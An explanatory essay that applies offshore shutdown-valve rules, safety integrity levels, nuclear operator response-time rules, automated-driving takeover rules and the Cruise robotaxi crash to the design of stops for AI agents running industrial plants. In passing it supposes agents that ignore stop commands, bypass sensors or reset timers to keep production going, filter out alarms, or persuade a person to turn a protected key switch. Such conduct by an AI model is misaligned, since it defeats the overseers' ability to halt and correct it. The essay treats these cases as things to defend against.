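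The seabed valves take longer partly because hydraulic pressure from the platform holds them open and must be released before they can close. A unit on the seabed can release that pressure locally when the control signals work, but if they fail, the fluid has to drain back through a line that may be many kilometres long. One company objected that most deepwater systems with long lines would struggle to close their valves in five minutes, and wanted to set each facility's time from a hydraulic calculation. BSEE refused to write that method into the rule and said that a facility that could not meet the times after losing communication would need to shut in its wells.

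Another comment was about the order in which the valves close. If the deep valve closes before the valves above it, it has to stop a flowing well, which can wear or damage the valve. Replacing it may mean pulling the tubing out of the well. The rules for wells on the platform therefore require the upper valve to close first.

BSEE described the times for seabed wells as "reasonable, but conservative, limits" based on current best practice. It did not derive them from each platform's process safety time, so an owner of another kind of plant cannot adopt 45 seconds as a safe limit for an AI agent's process stop. The owner can still follow BSEE's example by specifying when the clock starts, which valve must close and what happens if the control link is down. The 45 seconds start at automatic detection or when someone triggers the stop, and no clause limits how long a person may take to notice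 the danger.

After an emergency shutdown or fire, the company must drain the hydraulic pressure so that nobody can reopen the valves by accident. This also prevents an AI agent that is still connected from opening them. But the rules allow an hour before the draining starts, or up to 24 hours with a timer, so someone needs to disconnect the agent in the meantime.

The eCFR's *Emergency shutdown (ESD) system* also requires electronic emergency stop stations to use circuits that either trip when they lose power or monitor themselves for faults. At the boat landing, the company may instead fit a loop of breakable plastic tubing, which someone on a boat can snap to stop the platform. The system must conform to API RP 14C, the American Petroleum Institute's guide to designing platform safety systems, which gives the method for deciding which safety devices each vessel and pump needs. Where the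 guide and the federal rules conflict, the rules prevail.

### Hidden faults and the chance of failure

A control valve that sticks soon attracts attention because the process drifts. A shutdown valve may stay open for years, and if it has rusted in place, nobody knows until an emergency. Two international standards deal with such hidden faults. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and mainly addresses their makers, while IEC 61511 addresses the companies that design and run them in process plants. Both grade a safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL:

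| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Least number of successes expected |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 9 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 99 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 999 in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 9,999 in 10,000 demands |

The level applies to the whole function from sensor to valve, so a function with a SIL 3 controller and a poor valve does not reach SIL 3.

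A proof test reveals hidden faults by operating the function and checking that it works. Suppose faults arise at a constant rate λ and a test every T hours finds and repairs all of them. Just after a test, the chance of a hidden fault is zero. It then grows by about λ for every hour that passes and reaches λ × T just before the next test. An emergency may come at any time, so the average chance of failure is half of that:

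**PFDavg ≈ λ × T / 2**

With 2 hidden failures per million hours, the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) is 0.0088 with a yearly test (8,760 hours) and 0.00073 with a monthly test (730 hours). Testing the same valve monthly instead of yearly moves the function's calculated rating from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

The frequency of failed shutdowns also depends on how often the process needs the function. If a demand comes once in ten years and the function is tested yearly, a shutdown fails about once in 1,100 years. If an agent runs the process so close to its limits that it triggers the function every month, a demand almost always comes before a test can find a hidden fault, and a shutdown fails about once in 60 years. The SIL table above does not cover this case, because it is for functions with at most one demand a year. An owner should therefore count the shutdowns an agent provokes,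 even if they all succeed.

The formula's result is often too optimistic, for several reasons. One is that it assumes parts fail independently. If two such valves stand in series, and the plant is safe when either closes, the simple calculation gives a failure probability of about 0.0001. But the same dirt, frost or maintenance error may disable both. If one fault in ten has a common cause, the probability is almost 0.001, nearly ten times as high.

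Tests also miss some faults. A test may show that a valve closes in calm conditions but not that it can close against full flow. If the yearly test finds 90 percent of faults and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the average probability of failure on demand rises from 0.0088 to 0.017, and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

Testing can itself reduce protection. If each test disables a shutdown function for eight hours while the plant keeps running, monthly testing leaves the plant unprotected 1.1 percent of the time, more than the 0.88 percent that hidden faults contribute under yearly testing. A technician may also forget to reconnect something afterwards.

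The formula also leaves out design mistakes, such as a wrong trip point or a software error present from the first day, and this omission matters more for AI agents. The formula covers random faults, such as a broken spring, which arise at a rate that engineers can estimate from many similar parts. An agent that ignores a stop command under certain conditions has a design fault. Nobody can give that fault a meaningful λ, and a thousand successful tests under other conditions would not reveal it.

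### How companies test without stopping the plant

A full test of a shutdown valve closes it, which usually stops production. A partial-stroke test moves the valve only part of the way, often by 10 to 20 percent, and then opens it again. This shows whether the valve has stuck, which is a common fault, but not whether it closes fully or seals, so the full test is still needed. If a monthly partial-stroke test finds 60 percent of hidden faults and a yearly full test finds the rest, the average probability of failure falls from 0.0088 with the yearly test alone to 0.0039.

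US federal regulations (eCFR) set how often offshore operators must test their shutdown valves. They must test the platform's own valves every month for movement and leakage, and the rules allow no leakage. They must test seabed valves every three months and valves inside the wells every six. Seabed and well valves may leak up to 400 cubic centimetres of liquid a minute.

Companies must also test the electronic emergency shutdown system every three months by closing at least one well from a stop station, and they must use every station once before repeating any. This catches a wiring fault in one button that a test from the control room would miss. A plant with several ways to stop an AI agent, such as a button, a command and a network switch, should rotate its tests in the same way.

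The most useful precedent for agents is a rule for seabed pumps, which requires the company to run a complete function test, including a full shutdown, after any change to the software or equipment that affects the pump. A new version of an AI model can change an agent's behaviour more than most software updates do, so it should also prompt a full shutdown test. However, it is much harder to say how many trials are enough for an agent than for a pump.

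### How often the valves fail in tests

Norway publishes results from real tests every year. Havtil collects them from the companies on its continental shelf and compares them with norms that the industry has set for itself. Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026) gives these average shares of failed tests:

| Equipment | Facilities with tests in 2025 | Tests per facility | Failed in 2025 | Long-term average | Industry norm |
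|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riser shutdown valve, closing test | 70 | 12 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valve, leak test | 68 | 7 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Main valves on the wellhead, closing test | 83 | 100 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Safety valve inside the well | 85 | 86 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Blowdown valve | 65 | 50 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Relief valve | 71 | 71 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4% |

Riser shutdown valves sit on the pipes that rise from the seabed to the platform and do the same job as the US valve with the 45-second limit. Blowdown valves open in an emergency to send the gas already on the platform to the flare. Without blowdown valves, closing the inlets would leave high-pressure gas in the vessels, and a fire could burst them.

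The table probably makes the riser valves look worse than they are. Havtil averages the share of failed tests at each facility, so a facility with two tests counts as much as one with fifty. Seven closing tests failed in 2025 across 70 facilities that averaged 12 tests each. That is about 0.8 percent of all tests, which is below the norm. But seven failures are too few to show whether the valves meet the norm, because the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7 percent.

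The figures are even less informative for a single facility. One failure in 12 tests is 8 percent, so a facility that runs 12 tests a year either has no failures or far exceeds the 1 percent norm. It would need about a hundred tests, or eight years at this pace, before a single failure could be consistent with the norm. Havtil makes the same point about small numbers and notes that most facilities report no failures.

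The blowdown valves are more concerning because their yearly average exceeded the norm every year from 2011 to 2025 except 2024, when it matched the norm. This happened even though the industry relaxed the norm from 0.5 to 1 percent in 2016. In 2025, 20 of the 65 facilities exceeded the norm, and 43 exceeded it on their long-term average.

These shares differ from probabilities of failure on demand because a test comes at the end of the interval, when a hidden fault is most likely, whereas an emergency can come at any time. By the formula above, a share of 1.3 percent at the test corresponds to an average probability of about 0.65 percent over the interval. Failures of the sensor or the logic, and any faults that the test misses, add to this figure.

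Havtil concludes that risk in the Norwegian industry has been stable or improving on nearly all of its indicators. Even so, after decades of practice and regular testing, the industry's shutdown valves still fail about one test in a hundred. An owner who claims a lower failure rate for a new, rarely tested stop mechanism on an AI agent should have to show the test results.

### The price of a needless shutdown

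A spurious trip interrupts production and can be dangerous. The plant has to flare gas, its pipes cool and contract, and operators must then restart it, which takes many manual steps with some of the protections temporarily out of use. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while operators were restarting a unit. A high-level alarm on the tower they were filling had failed.

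Frequent false alarms also tempt operators to bypass the safety function. US offshore rules allow some bypasses within strict limits. For example, a company may bypass a pump's low-pressure sensor for up to 45 seconds when the pump starts, because its pressure is low then. For a longer bypass, someone has to monitor the pump. If the company bypasses part of the emergency shutdown system for maintenance, it must provide equivalent protection. An agent should not be allowed to bypass a sensor or reset a timer, because it could do so to keep production going, which is often the goal its owner gave it.

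Designers can reduce spurious trips by requiring high readings from more than one sensor before the plant stops. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in ten years. If either of two sensors can stop the plant, a spurious trip occurs once in five years, although a hidden fault in one sensor no longer prevents a shutdown. With two-out-of-three voting, the plant stops only when at least two of three sensors read high, so a spurious trip requires two false readings at the same time. If repairs take a day, that happens about once in 6,000 years, not counting faults that affect several sensors at once. The offshore rules allow this arrangement for seabed pumps that have more than two pressure sensors on each side.

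The same trade-off applies to monitors that halt an AI agent when its behaviour looks suspicious. If the monitor closes valves each time it raises an alarm, every false alarm causes a shutdown and a restart. It is usually better for the monitor to cut the agent's access and let conventional controls hold the process steady. The safety system should stop the equipment only if the process itself approaches its limits. Cutting access works only where the conventional controls can take over at once.

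### Triton and the safety system as a target

All the calculations above assume that nobody is trying to make the safety system fail. The people who built Triton, the malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, were trying to do that. They broke into a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's Schneider Electric safety controllers. From there they could load their own code into the controllers.

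Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and compared their results. This protects against a random fault in one processor, but an attacker can send the same false program to all three. The attackers made a mistake, however, and the processors' copies of the program failed a comparison. The controller then brought the plant to a safe state, as designed.

The malware shut the plant down in June and again in August. The owner mistook the first shutdown for an equipment fault and restarted the plant with the attackers still in its network. Only the second shutdown led to the investigation that uncovered them. An unexplained shutdown can therefore be evidence of tampering, and operators should find the cause before restarting the plant. The same applies if an AI agent had access to the network at the time.

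The controllers also had a physical key switch that determined whether they would accept a new program. Someone had left the key in the position that allowed changes. If it had been in its normal position, the attackers could not have loaded their code the way they did. The switch also helps protect against a capable agent, which cannot turn a key through a network, although it might persuade a person to turn it.

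US offshore rules do not yet cover such attacks in detail. BSEE (2025) lists a planned rule on the cybersecurity of all operational technology controls for offshore energy. Until requirements are firmer, owners can keep the key in the run position, install an alarm that sounds when anyone turns it, and keep agents off the workstations that program the safety controllers. If an agent needs readings from those controllers, a one-way link can supply them without letting it send commands.

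## Nuclear plants: when a human is too slow to be counted on

The operator of the pressure vessel had 20 to 40 seconds between the alarm and the trip point, which is too little time to rely on a human response. Nuclear regulators have formal rules for this kind of judgement. When engineers analyse an accident, they assume that nobody does anything useful for a set period, during which the automatic systems have to keep the plant safe. Engineers call this giving the operator no credit.

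### The automatic trip

A reactor trip is the rapid insertion of control rods, which stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In most pressurised water reactors, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. When a measured value such as the pressure crosses its limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets and the rods fall in within a few seconds. A loss of power also releases the rods.

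The reactor still needs cooling after the trip because radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat. This heat is about 6 percent of full power at first and more than 1 percent an hour later. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 180 megawatts at first and over 30 after an hour, enough to melt the fuel if cooling stops. Emergency cooling therefore also starts automatically.

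Operators have to step in later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17* describes 1970s reactors in which operators had to switch the emergency cooling to another water source by hand after a pipe broke. They had to finish before the first tank ran dry, and the time available depended on the size of the break. Safety analysts must determine how soon operators can be relied on to complete such an action.

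### The 30-minute rule

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), states that safety systems should start automatically in any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, and that no human action should be necessary during that time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which ONR quotes, suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. The association of western European regulators, WENRA, also uses 30 minutes but accepts earlier human actions if the plant justifies them and its crews rehearse them on a full simulator.

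These bodies start the clock at different moments. WENRA counts from the event that begins the accident, and ONR counts from when the operator receives a signal that a safety system is needed. If a leak starts at noon and the alarm sounds at 12:10, the operator can be counted on to act from 12:30 under WENRA's rule and from 12:40 under ONR's. A reviewer of a 2008 white paper in NRC's files asked in a margin note, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" For an AI agent, counting from the alarm would leave out the time when the agent was already going wrong unnoticed.

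ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. Such a study would give a different answer for every plant and every accident. The figure is a design principle that forces owners to build automatic systems large enough to cope alone. It rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand.

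The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 fits that premise. Emergency cooling started automatically within minutes, but the operators misread their instruments, believed the reactor had too much water and cut the flow back, and part of the core melted. ONR accordingly expects the design to prevent operators from disabling a safety system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it, but to let them start a safety system early or repair one that has failed.

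In a hypothetical case, an alarm sounds at minute 0, the crew needs 12 minutes to understand the fault and 6 minutes to start a pump, and the pump must be running by minute 50. Under the rule, the analysis assumes the crew begins to start the pump at minute 30, so it is running at minute 36, with 14 minutes to spare. If the crew needed 35 minutes to understand the fault, the analysis would use minute 35 instead. If the pump had to be running by minute 25, the crew would probably have it running by minute 18, but the analysis could not rely on them, so the plant would need an automatic start.

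ONR applies the 30-minute rule to the deliberately pessimistic analysis of accidents that a plant is designed to withstand. Estimates of the plant's overall risk use realistic response times. Existing plants may depart from the rule if their owners show that automation is not reasonably practicable and that the crew has enough time to act.

### Shorter times in the US standard

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) chose times that depend on the type of accident. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, specifies how much time must be available before a safety analysis may give an operator credit. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, list the values:

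| Expected frequency of the event at one reactor | Time to diagnose | Time to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 minute, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 minutes |
| Once in 100 to 1 million years | 20 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 minutes |

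A manipulation is a single step such as turning a switch. Rarer accidents get more time, presumably because crews recognise them less readily.

Unlike the flat 30 minutes, these values are based on experiments. According to Lee and colleagues, they come from measurements of crews in simulators, which the Electric Power Research Institute and the reactor maker Westinghouse sponsored in 1984. The analysts pooled similar tasks from several pressurised water reactors and used the time by which 95 percent of responses should be complete. Even if a simulator reproduced an accident perfectly, about one response in 20 would take longer.

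The rules differ widely, as Lee and colleagues show for a break in the pipe that draws off reactor water for cleaning. The NRC lets the analysis of System 80, an American design, assume that the operator acts after 10 minutes. Analyses of Korean plants modelled on System 80 assume 30 minutes for the same break. The ANS values would give 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how often analysts expect the pipe to break. Lee and colleagues, who work for a company that designs Korean plants, consider 30 minutes too cautious. A longer assumed delay makes the calculated accident worse and reduces the margin the design can show. They add that the shorter times would first have to be verified for the Korean plants.

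American regulators were less convinced by the standard. In 1995, NRC staff proposed adopting it to settle which operator actions a plant should automate, a question open since 1978. NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety objected because it could not review the technical basis. NRC closed the question in 2000 with no new requirement, citing better training, simulators and emergency procedures, along with completed risk studies of every operating plant.

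An earlier estimate in the same NRC file shows why regulators prefer automation in the first minutes. It assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 demands under the stress of those minutes and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. NRC described the uncertainties of the whole estimate as very large. An early report held by NRC found virtually no objective data on how operators behave in severe accidents, partly because such accidents are rare.

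Plant owners still have reasons to replace automatic actions with manual ones. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) alerted every operating plant to a recent increase in such changes. NRC's review plan calls for a human factors review when such a change may reduce safety. An owner who removes an automatic limit because a supervisor now watches the AI agent is making the same kind of change and should have to justify it in the same way.

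ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), the current edition of the standard, covers how to calculate, validate and track the times for manual actions.

### How engineers validate an operator's time

NRC's most detailed published method for showing that people will act in time covers manual actions after a fire, and plants can find it in the 2007 report NUREG-1852. If fire destroys a valve's control cable, for example, someone may have to walk to the valve and turn it by hand. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

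The NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions.

Engineers first calculate how much time operators have to act, usually with a computer model of the plant. In one study the NRC published, analysts used such a model to find how soon after a leak operators had to start a cooling pump by hand to prevent core damage.

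The plant then times a real crew, from the first sign of the fire until someone confirms that the action has worked. The NRC wants a randomly chosen crew, not the one that trained most recently, and the smallest staff the plant allows. The tools stay in their usual places, nobody loosens stiff valve wheels beforehand, and the crew wears breathing masks if a real fire would require them.

The last step is to add a margin for whatever the drill cannot reproduce, such as smoke, fear, a locked door or hoses across the corridor. NRC found no usable data on how large this margin should be. It considered the ANS standard but judged the relevant data too limited and the technical basis unclear. It therefore brought together six experts in fields such as plant operation, fire risk and human factors, who met in April and May 2004. The meetings led to a suggested factor of two, so if the drill takes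 15 minutes, at least 30 should be available. NRC later abandoned the planned regulation and presents the factor as an illustration, not a requirement.

The experts wanted roughly 95 percent confidence that the action fails no more than once in 100 attempts, although they thought an exact numerical target impractical. Proving that with drills alone would take about 300 successes in a row. The NRC requires only one demonstration by one crew, plus repeats for complicated actions, so much of the confidence depends on the factor of two, which is based on expert judgement.

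If a crew fails the drill, the plant can station tools beside the valve, assign more people or find a quicker route. If that is not enough, it has to install physical protection such as a fire barrier. The NRC warns that a simple pass-or-fail evaluation may be impossible when a complicated action must be completed within tens of minutes.

The method also works well for an AI agent's stop. The plant would pick an ordinary shift, simulate the worst command that the agent has permission to send, and time the crew from that command until the process is safe. If this took five minutes, then with a safety factor of two the owner could rely on the stop only if harm would take at least ten minutes to occur. If harm would take six minutes, the crew would have finished in time but with too little margin. The plant should repeat the drill, like the full shutdown test, whenever the agent's model changes.

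### NRC's levels of AI have no response times

NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which the agency published in 2023 as NUREG-2261, contains a provisional scale of AI and autonomy for nuclear plants:

| Level | Who decides | Use in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | None |
| 1: Insight | People, with help from a machine | Guidance and optimisation that do not affect safety, security or control |
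| 2: Collaboration | People, who check and carry out the machine's recommendations | Recommendations that could affect safety, security or control |
| 3: Operation | The machine, under human supervision | Decisions and operations that could affect safety, security or control |
| 4: Fully autonomous | The machine, with no human intervention | Operation and control without reliance on human oversight |

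The NRC expects to examine the higher levels of autonomy more closely but sets no response time for any of them, so level 3 covers both a supervisor who has five seconds to stop the machine and one who has an hour. The older rules on operator actions would supply some of the missing times. On a plain reading of ONR's principles, a British plant with an AI at level 3 could not count on its supervisor during the first 30 minutes of a serious fault.

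Later work has not supplied the missing response times. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that a review for NRC found possible gaps in 71 of the agency's regulatory guides. He lists "implied manual actions" first among the gap categories. His working group favours new guidance, and new regulation is among its least preferred options. Neither Dennis nor NRC's current overview of its AI work gives a response time for any level of autonomy. That work includes a 2024 paper on principles with the British and Canadian regulators and a joint project with France and Germany on analysing text.

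According to Nuclear Engineering International, existing guidance for control rooms is meant to keep the air breathable and radiation low, but under autonomous operation it might shift towards protecting equipment. If nobody is in the control room, a response time measured there no longer applies. Someone who has to travel to the plant may need far longer than the IAEA's 60 minutes for actions outside the control room.

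The NRC now calls these technologies "super intelligence". Its *Super Intelligence* page attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026 and says the term covers the same systems as before, so the new name does not mean that plants have reached a higher level of autonomy.

In the same plan, the NRC distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automatic trip follows a fixed rule, such as dropping the control rods when the pressure exceeds a set value. In an autonomous system, training determines when the system acts and what it does. The good record of automatic trips is therefore no evidence that a second AI model, acting as a monitor, could replace them. The model may react as fast as a trip, but engineers cannot tell in advance exactly when it will act.

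### What an AI agent's owner can rely on

A manual stop cannot be the main protection when harm would occur before people can reliably respond and the equipment can stop. The nuclear rules support this principle for any plant, but 30 minutes is not necessarily the right figure for an AI agent, because reactor operators may have to choose among many possible diagnoses, and a wrong choice can make the accident worse.

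ONR accepts much shorter times for simple tasks. Its example is a crane driver, who is already controlling the load, can easily recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping the crane. The supervisor of an AI agent is rarely in that position, because the agent can fail in many ways and the supervisor may be busy with something else when it does.

An owner can make the supervisor's task more like the crane driver's by providing one clear alarm and the kind of single-button shutdown sequence that ISO allows. This would remove most of the need for diagnosis, so the supervisor would only have to decide whether something is wrong. The owner would still need to time supervisors on real shifts to learn how long that decision takes.

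ONR's ban on disabling a working safety system matters even more for an agent than for a person. An agent that misdiagnosed a fault, as the Three Mile Island operators did, could shut off the cooling within seconds, before anyone had read the first alarm. The plant's controllers should reject such a command while the safety system detects that cooling is needed.

A manual stop is still valuable even where the analysis doesn't rely on it. Automatic protection responds only to conditions its designers chose to measure, and an agent may cause harm in a way they didn't foresee. A person may notice a strange noise, a smell or a pattern of commands that makes no sense. Automatic protection can also fail. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the protection system sent a trip signal, but both circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stuck. An operator tripped the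 reactor by hand about 30 seconds later.

No safety analysis would have assumed such a quick response. The response worked partly because the manual switch also energised a separate coil in the breakers, which the automatic signal did not use at the time. Three days earlier the automatic trip had failed in the same way, but an operator had pressed the manual trip at almost the same moment, and nobody noticed the fault. After every manual stop of an AI agent, the owner should therefore check whether the automatic protection should have acted first, and whether it did.

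## Automated vehicles on roads and in mines

Cars are one of the few cases in which a level of automation comes with a stated time for a person to respond, and researchers have also measured how long people take. The designers of an automated car have to give its driver at least ten seconds, whereas a reactor's designers may have to assume that nobody acts usefully for the first 30 minutes of an accident.

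### Who watches and who responds

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Three of them matter here:

| SAE level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who must respond when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The driver, all the time | The driver, even without a warning |
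| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | The system | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions, such as within one city | The system | The system, which must reach a safe stop by itself |

Level 2 corresponds to acting under supervision on the ladder of autonomy for plants. Level 3 is closest to acting with a person on call, except that the person is already at the controls. Level 4 has no equivalent on the ladder, because the vehicle must stay safe even if no person responds. Companies that run Level 4 robotaxis employ remote staff, but mainly to provide guidance when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed.

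### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for roads that separate opposing traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a visual signal with a sound or vibration. The system must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, stopping in the least dangerous place it can reach. This manoeuvre may not start until ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

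The driver therefore has at least ten seconds to respond, and the car needs more time after that to stop. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in the ten seconds, then needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop, for a total of 19 seconds and 524 metres. The total is lower if the car slows down during the demand, which the rules allow. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop first, which means about half a kilometre ahead if the car keeps its speed.

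The regulation makes the system responsible for obstacles that appear suddenly, because they leave too little distance for a handover to the driver. The system must keep driving throughout the ten seconds and brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. The regulation does not rely on the driver to prevent a crash in that time, much as reactor safety rules do not rely on an operator early in an accident. Ten seconds would be a poor rule for an AI agent unless the agent also had to keep the process safe while it waited for a person.

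The car also checks that the driver can respond by looking for signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. If it detects fewer than two kinds of sign in 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h may therefore travel for 64 seconds before the car stops: 30 for the check, 15 for the warning, ten for the demand and nine for braking. An AI agent in a plant could run a similar check and hand over to conventional controls when its supervisor stops responding.

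To prevent accidental shutoff, the driver must press the system's control twice, for example, or hold it down, and must also have control of the steering. An emergency stop on a machine needs only a single action because it brings the machine to rest. Turning off a car's automation leaves the driver with a moving car, so stopping an agent without a handover would be dangerous. Automatic emergency braking must stay on after the driver takes over, and a plant's automatic protection should likewise stay on when someone disconnects an agent.

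### What the newer rules change

According to the United Nations, the regulation entered into force in January 2021 and at first limited the system to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The database entry *UN R157* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2022) also lists new provisions on lane changes and minimum risk manoeuvres. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre to reach the hard shoulder. The driver still gets at least ten seconds, but a car at the system's top speed now travels 361 metres in that time instead of 167.

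A separate regulation covers driver control assistance systems, which the United Nations treats as Level 2. The driver must supervise the system continuously, so even ten seconds of inattention would be a failure. The European Union does not require driver availability monitoring in fully automated vehicles, which have no driver to monitor. UN regulators have also drafted a general regulation for automated driving systems, with or without a driver on board. Manufacturers would have to provide a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe.

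### How long drivers take

Ten seconds looks long compared with the times measured in experiments. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people take over from automation. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from less than one second to almost 20 seconds.

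The average is the wrong figure to design for, because many people are slower. The 1.5-second spread describes differences between groups of drivers under different conditions. Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may take much longer than their group's average, and that the collisions occur among these outliers.

If drivers' response times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about four in ten drivers would take more than 2.7 seconds. One in 20 would take more than 5.5 seconds, one in 100 more than about eight, and one in 370 more than ten.

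Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of drivers' response times rise together, so conditions that slow the average driver also make the slowest drivers much slower. If both double in the example, about one driver in 14 takes longer than ten seconds. Drivers were slower on average when they held a phone or other device, did a task that occupied their eyes, or received only a visual request or no request at all. Age had no consistent effect.

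Drivers also responded faster in urgent situations, which makes the average hard to interpret, because a driver who takes six seconds may have been unable to respond sooner or may have seen no need to hurry. They were also faster when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. This suggests that experiments with repeated takeovers underestimate how long a first takeover would take on the road, perhaps after months without one. An operator who has never had to stop a particular AI agent similarly lacks recent practice.

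Another review, the *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3. It attributes a 64.7 percent reduction in takeover time to alerts and a 14.8 percent reduction to head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road. A 64.7 percent reduction would shorten a six-second takeover to about two seconds.

The largest reduction in response time therefore depends on the system detecting its own limits. An agent that misreads a tank level has no basis for alerting its supervisor, who then takes closer to six seconds than two to respond. A separate level alarm can provide the alert, as long as the agent cannot filter it out.

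### Taking the wheel and regaining control

Takeover time is usually measured until the driver first steers or brakes, but by then the driver may not yet know how fast the car behind is approaching or whether the next lane is free. Martens and Zhang point out that the 129-study analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Fatigue, alcohol and trust in the automation affect how well people drive just after taking over.

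Under UN Regulation No. 157, holding the wheel in response to a transition demand does not by itself turn the system off. The car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that their eyes are on the road or the mirrors. However, attention is easier to detect than understanding, and a driver can look straight at a hazard without realizing it is one.

In a plant, the difference between stopping and taking over is even greater. An operator can shut the process down with a single button and skip most of the diagnosis, but running it by hand requires knowing which valves the agent has moved, which commands are still waiting and how temperatures are changing. Owners should therefore time two drills, one ending when the process is in a safe state and the other when the crew has it under stable manual control. The 2.7 seconds from driving studies is not a suitable benchmark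 for either drill, because those drivers were already seated at the controls.

### A car that stopped and then moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

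| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 seconds before | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| 0.25 seconds before | The robotaxi issues braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h and then runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds after | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds after | It starts moving again, with her underneath |
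| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 seconds after | Its software reacts to a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 seconds after | It comes to its final stop |

The robotaxi dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h as it tried to pull over and reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that, despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least dangerous outcome.

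Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the second movement to an error in classifying the collision. The car was supposed to pull over after some collisions and stay put after others. The software misclassified this one as a side impact, so the car started to pull over. Cruise then changed the software so that the car would remain stationary in the same situation.

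The first stop worked, but it lasted only a twentieth of a second, so no person could have kept the car still. Regulation No. 157, which does not cover robotaxis, requires manual input before a car moves again after a minimum risk manoeuvre, much as a factory machine does after an emergency stop. After emergency braking, the car may drive off by itself. The regulation also requires the car to respond to a collision as a careful driver would, which it can do only if it recognises what has happened.

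Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed the remote staff's permission to move again, since its sensors had recently tracked a pedestrian whom another car then struck. The staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened. Requiring the car to wait for their approval would have added little delay and prevented it from dragging the pedestrian. The same requirement should apply to an AI agent after any automatic shutdown it cannot explain.

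Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to NHTSA, 950 vehicles had the recalled software. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 47.5 million miles a year, and such a collision would happen between about once every two years and almost five times a year. An error that is very rare for one agent can happen regularly when a company runs hundreds of copies.

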